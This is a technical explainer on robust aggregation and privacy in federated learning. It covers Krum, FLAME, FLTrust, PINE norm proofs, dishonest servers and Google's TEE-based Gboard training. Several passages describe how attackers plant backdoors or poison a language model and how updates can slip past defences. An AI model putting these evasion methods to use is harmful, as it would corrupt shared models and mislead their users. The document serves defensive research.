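"Untrusted" has a fairly narrow meaning here. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), a Google white paper, says that secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server if the server and enough of the clients follow the protocol. In June 2023 Google launched its first language model trained with the combination, which predicted the next word in US English as well as its predecessor did. The model's formal privacy guarantee, however, came from a separate method in which the server adds noise. For a tool that helps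 Android users select text, Google relied on noise added by the clients, but *Federated Learning in Practice* acknowledges that there was too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee. Phone owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but not the software on the server.

Google also had to rely on the phones to clip their own updates. According to the white paper, each request to the server carried evidence that the client was genuine, to keep out botnets. This gives some assurance about clipping, since an unmodified app will clip as programmed. But it is a check on the software, and an attacker who gets past it can send a masked update containing any numbers.

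## Which other defences need the same trust?

Norm clipping needs only the norm of each update. Most other defences against malicious clients need more information about each update, so hiding the updates from the server disables them too. *BackFed* makes the usual assumption that the server is trustworthy and can read every update. Some defences don't need that assumption, because they use only the sum of the updates or run on the clients, but they don't limit what a malicious client can send.

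### Comparing clients' values

Suppose five clients train a model with one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while an attacker sends 8.9. The average is 2.0, four times the largest honest value.

A server could use the median instead, which is the middle value, 0.3. With many parameters, it takes the median of each one separately, which is called the coordinate-wise median. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines both this and the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2, the server drops 0.1 and 8.9 and gets 0.33. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves error bounds for both rules. The trimmed mean has the better bound, but the median needs weaker assumptions about the data.

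Clipping at M = 1 would give 0.42, so both rules do better in this example. Under either rule, an attacker who sends 8.9 has no more influence than one who sends 0.6. But both rules require the server to sort the clients' values for every parameter, and it can't do that from a sum. For example, these five values add up to 10, but so would five values of 2.0, whose median is 2.0.

Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious and gives each update a score:

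score of uᵢ = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ closest to uᵢ

It then uses only the update with the lowest score. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the requirement as n ≥ 2f + 3, so five clients are just enough to tolerate one attacker. Each score in the example covers two neighbours. Krum picks the update 0.2, which scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The next lowest score is 0.05, and the attacker's is about 145.

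A round with 20 clients has 190 pairs of updates to compare, and a round with 1,000 has 499,500. The server can't work out any of the distances between updates from their sum. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) builds a secure aggregation scheme around Krum so that the rule can work on hidden updates, but this requires a different protocol from one that reveals only a sum.

It isn't clear that the extra information helps much in practice. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) tested eight robust rules against five attacks. All the rules got much worse when clients held different kinds of data, and some failed even without an attacker. This is a serious weakness in federated learning, where an honest client with unusual data can easily look like an outlier.

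A well-informed attacker can also keep its update close enough to the honest ones to be accepted. In *Hammer and Anvil*, the attacker knows all the honest updates and searches the line between their average and its own preferred update for the most harmful point that Krum will still select. One attacker among 20 clients was enough to plant a backdoor this way. Few real attackers would know that much, but the paper deliberately tests the worst case.

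### Comparing directions

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine three steps. The server first measures the angle between every pair of submissions, using the cosine distance:

cosine distance between a and b = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The server clusters the updates by these distances and discards those that point in an unusual direction. It then clips the remaining updates to the median norm, averages them and adds noise.

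The running example from the first section shows why FLAME needs more than one step. FLAME compares the clients' trained models, but updates are easier to follow here. Nine honest clients send (1, 0). An attacker who sends (1, 20) has a cosine distance of 0.95 from them and is easy to filter out. If the attacker sends (100, 20) instead, the distance is only 0.02, and the update may well pass the filter. The server then shortens that update to norm 1, leaving about 0.2 in the backdoor parameter, or 0.02 after averaging. The noise is meant to disrupt what is left.

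FLAME therefore needs all the pairwise angles as well as the norms. Nguyen and colleagues assume that fewer than half the clients are malicious and that the attacker has no control over the server. They also describe a version that several servers run together to hide updates from a curious server.

In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small, clean dataset, trains on it, and checks whether each client's update points in a similar direction to its own. Because this check doesn't compare clients with one another, it can work even when a large fraction of them are malicious, as it did in experiments on six datasets.

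The server still has to read each update, and clients must also trust it to choose the data that defines a normal update. If one of several competing banks ran the server, it could choose data that favoured its own customers. *BackFed* argues that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. That seems too strong, since the server could use public data or data from volunteers, but such data may not resemble what the clients hold.

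### Working with the sum alone

A server that sees only the sum of the updates can still change the model after averaging. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has the server clip the norm of the whole model instead of each update. The server then adds Gaussian noise in every round except the last. When the finished model is used, the server makes many noisy copies of it and takes a majority vote of their predictions. For each input, it can then calculate a radius within which the attackers' changes to the training data did not change the prediction.

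The other defences here don't offer this kind of guarantee for individual predictions. But it assumes that the attackers all act in a single round, and that they get their updates by training on altered data and scaling the result. It doesn't cover a client that sends an arbitrary vector round after round. Clipping the model also does little against model replacement, because the attacker's substitute can have the same norm as an ordinary model. Most of the protection has to come from the noise, which lowers accuracy. In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), noise strong enough to stop the paper's attack in most rounds cut the model's accuracy on its main task by nearly half.

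The server can also train the averaged model further on clean data. *Hammer and Anvil* does this with 2,000 images, which is 4% of the training set and less than an average client holds. The learning rate starts high to remove the backdoor, and the server clips its own gradients to keep the high rate from ruining the model. This clipping doesn't limit the clients' updates.

Fine-tuning removed a simple backdoor that one attacker among 20 had planted. When the attacker scaled up its updates, fine-tuning failed, and the backdoor still worked on 87% of the inputs meant to trigger it. Removing a strongly embedded backdoor takes larger changes to the model, which also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Secure aggregation makes this worse because it lets the attacker scale its updates as much as it likes.

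The same paper therefore pairs fine-tuning with defences that act on individual updates. Fine-tuning combined with FLAME, Krum or a similar filter withstood eight attackers out of 20. However, a defence counted as broken only if the backdoor worked at least about half the time, and with one of the filters it still worked 36% of the time. Accuracy was between 75% and 80%, compared with about 84% without a defence. All three combinations compare clients with one another, so none of them works if the server sees only the sum of the updates. Combining fine-tuning with norm clipping raised the number of attackers needed to break the defence from one to four.

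Neither CRFL nor fine-tuning needs confidentiality trust, because the server never uses an individual update. Both still need integrity trust. In principle, clients with the sum, the clean data and the random seed could check the server's later steps by repeating them, but they would still need assurance that the sum was right.

### Changing how honest clients train

Honest clients can also adjust their training before they mask their updates. Ordinary training on clean data may leave a backdoor largely intact, because the data contains few of the inputs that trigger it. *FL-WBC* (2021) changes local training to remove an attack that has already got past the server's defences and into the model. In its experiments, it did this in fewer rounds than competing methods and reduced accuracy less. LeadFL, which *FedNIA* (2025) cites, is a similar defence, described in its title as "client self-defense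 against model poisoning".

These methods are compatible with secure aggregation because the server doesn't have to inspect anything. But a malicious client can ignore them, just as it can skip client-side clipping.

*FedDefender* (2023), another client-side method, is explicitly meant to support a server's existing defences. This is probably the right role for client-side methods in general, but secure aggregation rules out most of those defences.

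### Aggregating in small groups

As a compromise, a server can divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and filter the group sums.

Zhao, Wan and Guan, in *ClusterGuard*, assign clients to new groups at random in every round. Each client contributes a random value with a proof that it is valid, and the combined values determine the groups, so that neither the server nor a client can choose them. The server trains on a small clean dataset, as in FLTrust, and rejects groups whose average has an unusual size or direction. If every group looks suspicious, it rejects the whole round. (The paper's pseudocode keeps the groups least similar to the server's own update, but its text makes clear that it means the opposite.)

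The group size is hard to choose. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers, and the server discards every group that contains one. The figures in the table come from counting the possible random groups. The last column gives the chance that everyone else in an honest client's group is an attacker. Those attackers could then help the server isolate the honest client's update, as Sybils can.

| Clients per group | Groups | Groups without an attacker, on average | Honest updates kept, out of 80 | Chance that an honest client is alone among attackers |
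|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80 | Server reads every update |
| 2 | 50 | 32 | 64 | 20% |
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 20 | 5 | 0.03 | Fewer than 1 | Negligible |

Groups of four already waste half of the honest updates. At a 0.7% risk per round, an honest client has about a 52% chance of being exposed at least once over 100 rounds with new groups each time. Groups of ten almost eliminate that risk but leave only about one clean group per round.

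Attackers are also harder for the filter to detect in large groups. If an attacker sends (1, 20) and three honest clients each send (1, 0), their average is (1, 5), which points in a very different direction from the honest updates. With 19 honest clients, the average is (1, 1), which is much closer to the honest direction.

The server can clip the group sums as well, with a bound of lM for a group of l clients. With f attackers, at most f groups contain one, so

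length of those groups' part of the average ≤ f × lM/n

This is l times the limit for clipping each update. With one attacker among 100 clients in groups of four, the limit rises from 0.01M to 0.04M.

Zhao and colleagues assume there are fewer attackers than groups, so at least one group has no attackers. They also test group sizes that break this assumption. With 20% of clients training on false labels, accuracy on pictures of clothing fell only from 82.4% with groups of four to 78.9% with groups of ten. That is a good result, but averaging already dilutes false labels, and none of the attacks they tried plants a backdoor.

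Their privacy evidence is also limited. An attack that reconstructs images failed against groups of two to 20 clients, but the text-recovery attack in the previous section succeeded against the averaged updates of four clients, which is the default group size in the accuracy experiments.

Median-of-means, another rule that *Hammer and Anvil* tests, takes the average of each group and then the coordinate-wise median of those averages. It could run on group sums without clean data. It held against one attacker among 20 but failed against two.

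In *FASIL*, by Karakoç, Güvenç Paltun and colleagues, clients reveal part of each update instead. They divide their updates into pieces and mask each piece separately. Once the server has received all the masked pieces, it chooses which ones the clients must reveal, so an attacker can't know in advance which pieces will be inspected. But if an attacker changes one piece out of ten and the server opens two at random, the server misses the changed piece 80% of the time, which could be enough for an attack that needs only one round. The revealed pieces can also leak data, especially if they include the first layer, from which a server can sometimes extract an image.

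### Why clipping is the easiest rule to keep

Of the rules that act on individual clients, norm clipping is the cheapest to apply to hidden updates. An update's norm depends on one client's data, so the client can clip its own update and then prove that the result is short enough. If the update has d entries, the condition to check is

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² ≤ M²

The check doesn't need a division or a square root, and it needs to reveal only whether the update passed. It rejects long updates instead of shortening them, but honest clients have already shortened theirs. M can also be fixed before the round begins.

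By contrast, a client can't prove on its own how far its update is from another client's hidden update, because it doesn't know that update. A median likewise depends on every client's values. FLTrust's comparison involves only one client at a time, but checking it would require the server's reference update, and publishing that would show attackers what to imitate.

Designers of private filters work to make comparisons more efficient. *FLiPD*, by Chandran, Önen and Schneider, counts the bits in which two updates differ, which takes less work in a secure computation than measuring an angle. Its servers still have to compare every pair of updates.

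Even the norm check may not be efficient. *Hammer and Anvil* says that zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about data is true without revealing the data, can enforce a norm bound efficiently. But Karakoç and colleagues say that these proofs are much less efficient than splitting the work between two servers.

| Defence | Information the server needs | Works if the server sees only one sum? | Still needs integrity trust? |
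|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping by the server | Each update's norm | No | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | Sorted values for every parameter | No | Yes |
| Krum | Distance between every pair of updates | No | Yes |
| FLAME | Angle between every pair, then the norms | No | Yes |
| FLTrust | Each update's similarity to the server's own | No | Yes, including for the clean data |
| CRFL | The sum | Yes, but sets no limit per client | Yes |
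| Fine-tuning after averaging | The sum and clean data | Yes, but sets no limit per client | Yes, including for the clean data |
| FL-WBC, LeadFL | Nothing beyond the sum | Yes, but malicious clients can ignore it | Yes, for the averaging |
| ClusterGuard | One sum per group and clean data | No | Yes, including for the clean data |

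## Can several servers check the bound without seeing the updates?

A client can hide its update from each of two servers by splitting it into two random-looking pieces and sending one to each. The servers jointly check each update's norm, discard any update whose norm exceeds the bound, and add up the rest. However, the two operators could read every update by pooling their pieces, so clients have to trust them not to.

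### Splitting an update

The pieces are called secret shares. The client picks one share at random and computes the other so that the two add up to the update. The arithmetic wraps around at a number q, as it does for the masks in secure aggregation. For example, suppose q is 397, the norm bound M is 2, and two clients take part.

| | Update | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
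| Client 1 | (1, 0) | (250, 131) | (148, 266) |
| Client 2 | (1, 1) | (39, 320) | (359, 78) |
| Total | (2, 1) | (289, 54) | (110, 344) |

Server A receives a random pair of numbers whatever client 1's update is, so it learns nothing about the update from (250, 131). Each server adds up its own column. The sum of the two totals is (399, 398), which wraps to (2, 1), the sum of the updates. If a client disconnects before sending its shares, the servers leave it out and have no masks to repair.

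The norm is harder because it involves squares. If server A holds s and server B holds t, the entry is x = s + t, and

x² = s² + 2st + t²

Server A can compute s² and server B can compute t², but neither can compute 2st alone. The standard solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, all prepared in advance and split between the servers. To multiply two hidden numbers x and y, the servers reveal x − a and y − b, which look random because a and b are. They then use the identity

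xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + c

Both servers know x − a and y − b, so each can work out its own share of xy.

### Letting the client do the multiplication

An update with a million entries needs a million squares, and a million Beaver multiplications per client would be a lot of work for the servers. *Prio* (2017), a system by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh for collecting statistics from many users, gives most of this work to the client. The client already knows its update, so it can do the multiplications itself and send the servers shares of the answers. It also has to prove that the answers are right, using what Prio calls a secret-shared non-interactive proof. *PriRoAgg* (2024), which adapts this proof to another form of secret sharing, outlines the steps:

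1. The client finds a polynomial f that passes through the first factor of every multiplication, so that f(1) is the first factor of the first multiplication, f(2) is that of the second, and so on. It does the same for the second factors with a polynomial g.
2. It multiplies the polynomials to get h = f × g. Then h(1), h(2) and so on are the products, and the client splits h between the servers.
3. The servers compute their own shares of f and g from their shares of the update. They pick a random point r and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r), which takes a single Beaver multiplication.

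For the update (1, 20), both f and g are 19t − 18, which equals 1 at t = 1 and 20 at t = 2. If the client sends a false h, then h − f × g is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2, so it is zero at no more than two of the 397 points. The servers therefore miss the false h with probability at most 2/397, or about 0.5%. With q near 2⁶⁴, a common choice, the probability is at most about one in nine trillion, even for an update with a million entries.

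The servers now hold shares of the squared norm and must compare it with M² without seeing it. The client sends shares of the binary digits of two numbers, the squared norm and M² minus the squared norm. The servers check that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the two numbers add up to M². For client 2, the squared norm is 2 and M² is 4, so both numbers are 010 in binary. If the squared norm were 5, the second number would be −1, which wraps to 396 and doesn't fit into three binary digits.

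### How a long update can look short

This check has a gap because it tests the squared norm only modulo q. In the running example, the attacker sends (1, 20). Its squared norm is 1 + 400 = 401, which wraps to 4. This equals M², so the attacker passes with a proof that contains no false statements.

The gap is larger at realistic sizes. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) considers updates with a norm of at most 2¹⁵ after conversion to whole numbers, and a q of about 2⁶⁴. A squared norm wraps only if it reaches q, so the update's norm must be at least 2³². An update that passes the check by wrapping is therefore more than 130,000 times longer than the bound allows.

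Earlier methods keep the sum of squares below q by having the client share every binary digit of every entry, which lets the servers check that each entry is small. But each digit is sent as a full number modulo q, so a client that needs 16 digits per entry sends 16 times as much data. An earlier, more efficient protocol checked the norm only approximately and could accept updates whose norm was 50 times the bound.

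PINE (Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement) checks the exact bound without splitting up the entries. If a squared norm is acceptable modulo q, its true value is either at most M² or at least q. The servers only have to tell these two cases apart, and the gap between M² and q is very large.

To do so, they use a random vector z with one entry per parameter. Each entry is 0 with a probability of one half, and 1 or −1 with a probability of one quarter each. They then look at

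y = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_d u_d

Both servers know z, so each can independently compute its share of y. To prove that y lies between −αM and αM, where α is a constant, the client sends binary digits for this one number instead of for every entry.

If the update is within the bound, y falls outside those limits with probability at most 2e^(−α²), or about one in 4,000 for α = 3. If the squared norm has wrapped, y falls inside them at most half the time, provided q is large enough compared with M. In the example, with α = 2, the limits are −4 and 4. An honest update of (1, 0) gives −1, 0 or 1 and always passes. The attacker's (1, 20) passes only if z₂ is 0, which happens exactly half the time. Otherwise y has an absolute value of at least 19 and the update fails.

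Rothblum and colleagues prove the general result in two cases. In the first, one entry is larger than the whole permitted range. If the sum of the others lies inside the range, adding or subtracting the large entry pushes y out. If that sum lies outside, a zero in z for the large entry leaves y outside. Either way, y ends up outside at least half the time. In the second case, no entry is that large and many entries contribute to y, which then roughly follows a normal distribution too wide for y to land in the range often.

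PINE repeats the test because a single run catches only half of all cheats. Honest clients occasionally fail a test, and the servers could learn something about an update from which tests it failed, so the client proves that enough tests passed without revealing which ones. By default, three quarters have to pass. The probability that a wrapped update passes that many of r tests is at most e^(−r/8), which is below 2⁻⁵⁰ for 280 tests. If all the tests have to pass, 50 are enough, but the limits have to widen to about 6.3M so that honest clients almost never fail.

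In the non-interactive version, which is meant for practical use, the client computes z from a cryptographic hash of the shares instead of waiting for the servers to choose it. The client can't pick z directly, but an attacker can try different shares on its own computer until the hash gives a z that suits it. Rothblum and colleagues prove their error probabilities for the interactive version and warn that the non-interactive one needs a lower error probability to allow for these repeated attempts, so 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is a safer target than 2⁻⁵⁰.

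### What the check costs

The table shows how much extra data a client sends compared with sharing its update without any check. The figures come from Rothblum and colleagues and are for a q of about 2⁶⁴.

| Entries in the update | Data without a check | PINE, error 2⁻⁵⁰ | PINE, error 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Earlier digit-by-digit methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 kB | 22% | 43% | Over 1,500% |
| 100,000 | 800 kB | 3.2% | 6.3% | Over 1,500% |
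| 1 million | 8 MB | 0.49% | 0.97% | Over 1,500% |
| 10 million | 80 MB | 0.13% | 0.26% | Over 1,500% |

For a model with a million parameters, the check adds about 40 kB with PINE and more than 120 MB with the earlier methods. PINE's overhead shrinks relative to the size of the update as models get larger, because the number of tests doesn't depend on the number of parameters and the rest of the proof grows only with the square root of that number.

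The percentages make PINE look slightly better than it is, because the baseline already uses 64 bits for entries that need about 15. Prio+, a related system, sends only about 15 bits per entry, but its two servers must run a demanding setup and exchange more data with each other than PINE's clients send.

ELSA, a two-server system for federated learning by Rathee and colleagues, avoids the resource-intensive cryptography by having clients supply the setup material. According to Rothblum and colleagues, each client then sends more data than with PINE. Clients can send most of this data in advance, which suits hospitals that train together for months better than anonymous phones that contribute once.

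### Clipping and comparing hidden updates

Prio and PINE either accept or reject an update. Two servers can also clip an update, or compare it with other updates, if they do more of the computation jointly.

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) describes a two-server protocol for defences that rely on distances between updates, such as Krum. Each server subtracts its shares of every pair of updates, and the two servers then use Beaver triples to compute the squared distances, which only the second server sees. The second server runs the defence and gives each update a weight. The two servers compute the weighted sum together, and the first server publishes it. The result is the same as running the defence without privacy, and clients spend at most twice as long uploading.

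The same steps could carry out norm clipping. If the servers add an all-zero update, its distance from a client's update equals the norm of the client's update. The second server could then give every update u with a norm above M a weight of M/‖u‖, and a malicious client could not skip this step. However, the second server would learn all the norms.

He et al. consider the leak of distances between updates minor for large models. In two dimensions, a server that knows three updates can usually locate a fourth from its distances to them, but with a million parameters it would need about a million known updates. A server could get some of these from malicious clients. The paper is inconsistent about this risk. Its security model allows a server to collude with malicious clients, but it later assumes that servers have no incentive to, perhaps because they would face a huge penalty if caught.

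FLAME is a more demanding test because it filters updates by direction before clipping them. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Yordanov (2025) ran the entire defence on secret shares, using a simpler clustering method than FLAME's own. For 100,000 parameters, a round took 6.4 seconds and 385 MB of data with 10 clients, and 55 seconds and 8.3 GB with 50.

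Comparing directions accounts for nearly all of that growth. With 50 clients, it took 41 of the 55 seconds and 8.0 of the 8.3 GB. Measuring the norms, finding their median and clipping together took 2.6 seconds and about 0.26 GB. The comparison needs one calculation for each of the 1,225 pairs of clients, whereas clipping needs only one per client.

Yordanov also tried a "leaky" version that reveals the norms and the angles between updates. It saved only two seconds with 50 clients, and he concluded that this wasn't worth the loss of privacy. All these figures come from one workstation with a simulated network and a delay of one millisecond, so servers in different cities would be slower. The models were also small, and with 300,000 parameters the machine could handle no more than ten clients. Yordanov did not test whether the modified defence still stops backdoors.

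### What a dishonest server can change

An update can be split into shares that must all be added together to recover it. Servers missing even one share learn nothing about the update, so privacy requires only that at least one server doesn't collude. Under the same condition, Prio's proof shows malicious servers only whether the input is valid. PINE uses two servers and keeps the update private even if one of them is malicious.

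The sum is much easier to corrupt. If server B in the first example reports a total of (110, 345) instead of (110, 344), the result becomes (2, 2) instead of (2, 1). Server A can't detect the change, because two clients within the bound could have produced (2, 2) by each sending (1, 1). If server B sees server A's total before sending its own, it can choose the exact result.

A dishonest server can also defeat the norm check. The servers decide whether an update is valid by adding two numbers, one from each server. A malicious client can tell server B which share it sent to server A. Server B can then work out what server A will report and send whatever number makes the check pass. PINE's guarantee against long updates therefore holds against dishonest clients only if both servers follow the protocol.

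| Protocol | Condition for privacy | Does a correct result need every server to be honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Prio | At least one server is honest | Yes |
| PINE | One of the two servers is honest | Yes |
| ELSA | One of the two servers is honest | Rothblum and colleagues credit it only with privacy |
| He and colleagues | Both servers follow the protocol and don't collude | Yes |
| FLAME on secret shares (KIT) | One of the two servers is honest | No, an honest server detects changes |

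Adding servers therefore improves privacy but weakens integrity in most of these designs. With five servers, an attacker must control all five to read an update but only one to falsify the sum.

The KIT implementation avoids this by using the SPDZ2k protocol, which attaches a tag to every hidden value. The tag of a value x is αx, where α is now a secret key that no server knows. A server that changes x by e must also change the tag by αe, which requires guessing α. With ordinary arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴, it could add 2⁶³ to x and go undetected half the time, because the required change to the tag would depend only on whether α is odd or even. SPDZ2k adds 64 extra bits to each number, which reduces the chance of success to about 2⁻⁶⁴. A dishonest server can still halt the round by refusing to continue.

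Tags can also be used with a rule that needs fewer resources than FLAME's. AlphaFL, the system that Yordanov extended, combines norm checks with protection against a malicious server. With 40 clients and 100,000 parameters, AlphaFL took 8.8 seconds and used 146 MB, while FLAME took 39 seconds and used 5.4 GB on the same machine.

None of these checks stops a dishonest server from using fake clients (Sybils) to isolate one client's update, because an update of zeros passes the norm check. To prevent this, the honest server has to help decide who may take part, or add noise to its total before revealing it.

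### Finding servers that will not collude

Karakoc, Küpçü and Önen (2024) object in *Fault Tolerant and Malicious Secure Federated Learning* that having two or more non-colluding servers may not be realistic in most use cases, and they propose protocols that need only one server. Part of the difficulty is that clients can't detect collusion, because the messages they see stay the same if two operators copy their shares to each other. Clients therefore have to rely on contracts, the law and the operators' reputations.

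Some organisations have used this arrangement in practice. Rothblum and colleagues cite a 2018 test by Mozilla, which used Prio for telemetry (the usage data that software sends back to its maker), and a 2021 system by Apple and Google for analysing data from COVID-19 exposure notifications. In 2023 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, was drafting the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which builds on the same approach. The draft's software at the time still checked norms digit by digit, which took at least 16 times as much communication as sharing alone.

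These cases show that some projects can find a second operator, but they are weaker evidence that federated learning projects can. Both projects collected statistics, which involve far less data than repeated model updates, and the companies behind them are large enough to attract partners and to suffer public damage to their reputations if a partner cheats. A small app developer has neither advantage. Karakoc, Küpçü and Önen's objection seems about right for that developer but too pessimistic for a phone maker.

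Organisations that train together could run the servers themselves. If only two of several competing banks run them, both could gain by pooling their shares and reading the other banks' updates. If every bank runs one, each bank can count on at least one honest server, its own. This is feasible with a handful of banks, but every server has to stay online. Without tags like those in SPDZ2k, any one bank could also falsify the sum.

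## Can secure hardware stand in for a trusted server?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes the need for a second, independent operator. It is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so the operator can't read the program's memory, and it can show outsiders which program is running. That program can read every update, measure its norm and clip it.

### How the hardware supplies both kinds of trust

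The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine. If the isolation holds, clients don't have to trust the operator to keep their updates confidential.

Trusting the server's integrity requires remote attestation. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) explain that a TEE can issue a report containing a hash of its code, data from the program, and a signature made with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The data usually includes a public key that the program generated. By checking the signature, a client can confirm that genuine hardware is running code with that hash, and that only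 this code can decrypt what the client encrypts with the public key.

A client can't tell from a hash alone whether the code does any clipping. Eichner and colleagues, who designed the architecture that Google now uses, therefore publish the source code with build instructions, so that anyone can compile it, confirm that it produces the same hash, and read the lines that do the clipping. The hashes also cover the firmware and the operating system's kernel, because a tampered kernel could undermine a correct program.

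### Papaya

Meta was already using TEEs for aggregation in Papaya, a federated learning system it described in 2022. Phones send their updates without waiting for one another, and Intel SGX enclaves help combine them. According to Eichner and colleagues, Papaya hides the updates with random masks, which it generates from encrypted seeds that the phones supply. The enclave needs only the seeds to compute the sum of the masks, which the server then subtracts from the sum of the masked updates. Keeping the updates out of the enclave saves time, because large updates are slow to load.

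Like ordinary secure aggregation, Papaya appears to rule out clipping on the server, because its enclave receives only seeds, not updates. Eichner and colleagues write that outsiders also cannot verify what Papaya's server runs.

### One update from phone to average

In the design by Eichner and colleagues, a TEE decrypts each update in full. A program called the ledger holds the decryption keys in one TEE, and another TEE combines the updates.

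1. The phone trains on its data and computes an update.
2. It downloads the ledger's attestation report, the ledger's public key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the update and how many times. The phone goes no further unless the report and the policy pass its checks.
3. It encrypts the update with a fresh key and encrypts that key with the ledger's public key. It binds the policy to the result, so nobody can substitute another policy later, and uploads everything to ordinary storage.
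4. The operator starts an aggregation program in another TEE. The program sends the ledger its own attestation report. If the policy allows that program and the update has uses left, the ledger records the use and releases the key.
5. The program decrypts the update, clips it to M, adds it to the others and adds noise. Only the noisy result leaves the TEE.

An attacker gains nothing by encrypting a long update, because the program shortens it as an honest server would. The limit fM/n therefore holds again, although the operator can't read any of the updates.

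The design also protects a client even if the server has surrounded it with Sybils. The program adds all the noise itself, so the client's privacy doesn't depend on whether the other clients are real.

Sybils are still a problem for robustness, and a single phone could also act as several clients. In Eichner and colleagues' example, the phone's own software limits how often it uploads. A malicious phone could ignore that limit and send many updates, each of norm M.

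### Google's 2026 training system

Daly and colleagues describe the system that Google now uses to train language models for Gboard. It replaces the ledger with a key management service that runs on a cluster of TEEs. Each phone now encrypts its training data and uploads it once, instead of computing model updates, and TEEs in the data centre do all the training.

This stretches the usual idea of federated learning, in which data stays with its owner. Google researchers proposed a broader definition in 2024, under which clients must keep control of their data and of the programs that may use it, wherever the computation happens. That definition is defensible, but it makes a TEE failure more serious, because an attacker could get the training text itself instead of an update computed from it.

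The access policy contains the full Python training program and the hashes of the software that runs it. One TEE, the root, runs the program and shares the work with other TEEs after checking their attestation reports. The operator receives only the results that the program releases.

Before uploading, a phone checks that a public transparency log lists both the policy and the key service's software. An independent non-profit runs the log and can't change or remove old entries without leaving evidence. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related Google system for usage statistics. The paper explains that the log prevents a provider from showing different policies to different clients. Auditors can also use the log to find every program that could decrypt the data, without needing a participating phone.

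Somebody still has to read those programs. Phones could require an independent auditor's signature as well as Google's, but the production system that Eichner and colleagues described didn't use this option. Google also supplies the phone software that performs the checks, although it publishes the source code.

Daly and colleagues compare the new system with Google's earlier one, in which phones trained the model themselves. The table gives privacy loss in zCDP, a measure related to ε. Lower values mean stronger privacy.

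| Result | Earlier system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days of collection |
| Most rounds that used one phone's data, English model after 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| Relative noise level needed for a zCDP of 0.232, same model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy cost (zCDP) of the English models in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
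| Training time for those models | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the earlier system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point while the Japanese model trained, but 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. Preparing an upload for the new system takes much less work, so phones rarely fail to complete it. The new system also collects all the data before training starts, so it can spread each phone's contributions evenly over the run and therefore needs less noise for the same privacy.

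The live test had 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and how often people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed about the same, while the privacy loss, measured in zCDP, was a third as large. The two zCDP values correspond to ε of about 8.3 and 4.7 under the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The second is clearly better, but it still allows the probability of a given model to differ by a factor of more than 100 depending on whether one phone took part.

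Google has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters this way. Much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between them. Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration per model, so further tuning might improve the results.

### What attested training means for clipping

Daly and colleagues don't test the system against poisoning, so the consequences for malicious clients are inferences from its design. They mention poisoning only when they describe OpenFL, an Intel system that runs TEEs on the clients' own machines so that the server can check the training code before it accepts an update.

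A client in this system submits text instead of a vector, and attested code computes the vector and bounds its length. An attacker can't submit a vector of its choice, such as (1, 20), unless it finds text that the attested code would turn into that vector. Model replacement in its original form is also impossible, because the client can't multiply its update.

The attacker can still submit false data, such as invented messages in which the name of one bank always follows the words "the safest bank is". The code would correctly compute an update that teaches the model this association. That update could be as long as M, so the limit is still fM/n, but the attacker can push the model only in directions that some text produces. How much this restricts a skilled attacker is an open question, since a model can learn many things from text.

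The training schedule also limits how often an attacker can use the same upload. In the English model, no upload entered more than three of the first 5,000 rounds, and each round averaged 6,500 contributions. So one upload could add at most 3M/6,500 in total to the averages over those rounds, compared with 8M/6,500 under the earlier system's schedule. An attacker with many uploads could add that much with each one.

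If the TEEs work, OpenFL's approach should also limit an attacker to supplying false data. Eichner and colleagues point out that TEEs capable of this are not widely available on phones, so the approach suits hospitals better.

### What the operator can still do

Attested code blocks some, but not all, of the ways a malicious server can defeat clipping. The answers in the table are inferences from Google's two designs.

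| What the operator tries | Does attested code prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Skipping the clipping | Yes, because changed code has a different hash |
| Using a larger M for a favoured client | Yes, if the published program fixes M for everybody |
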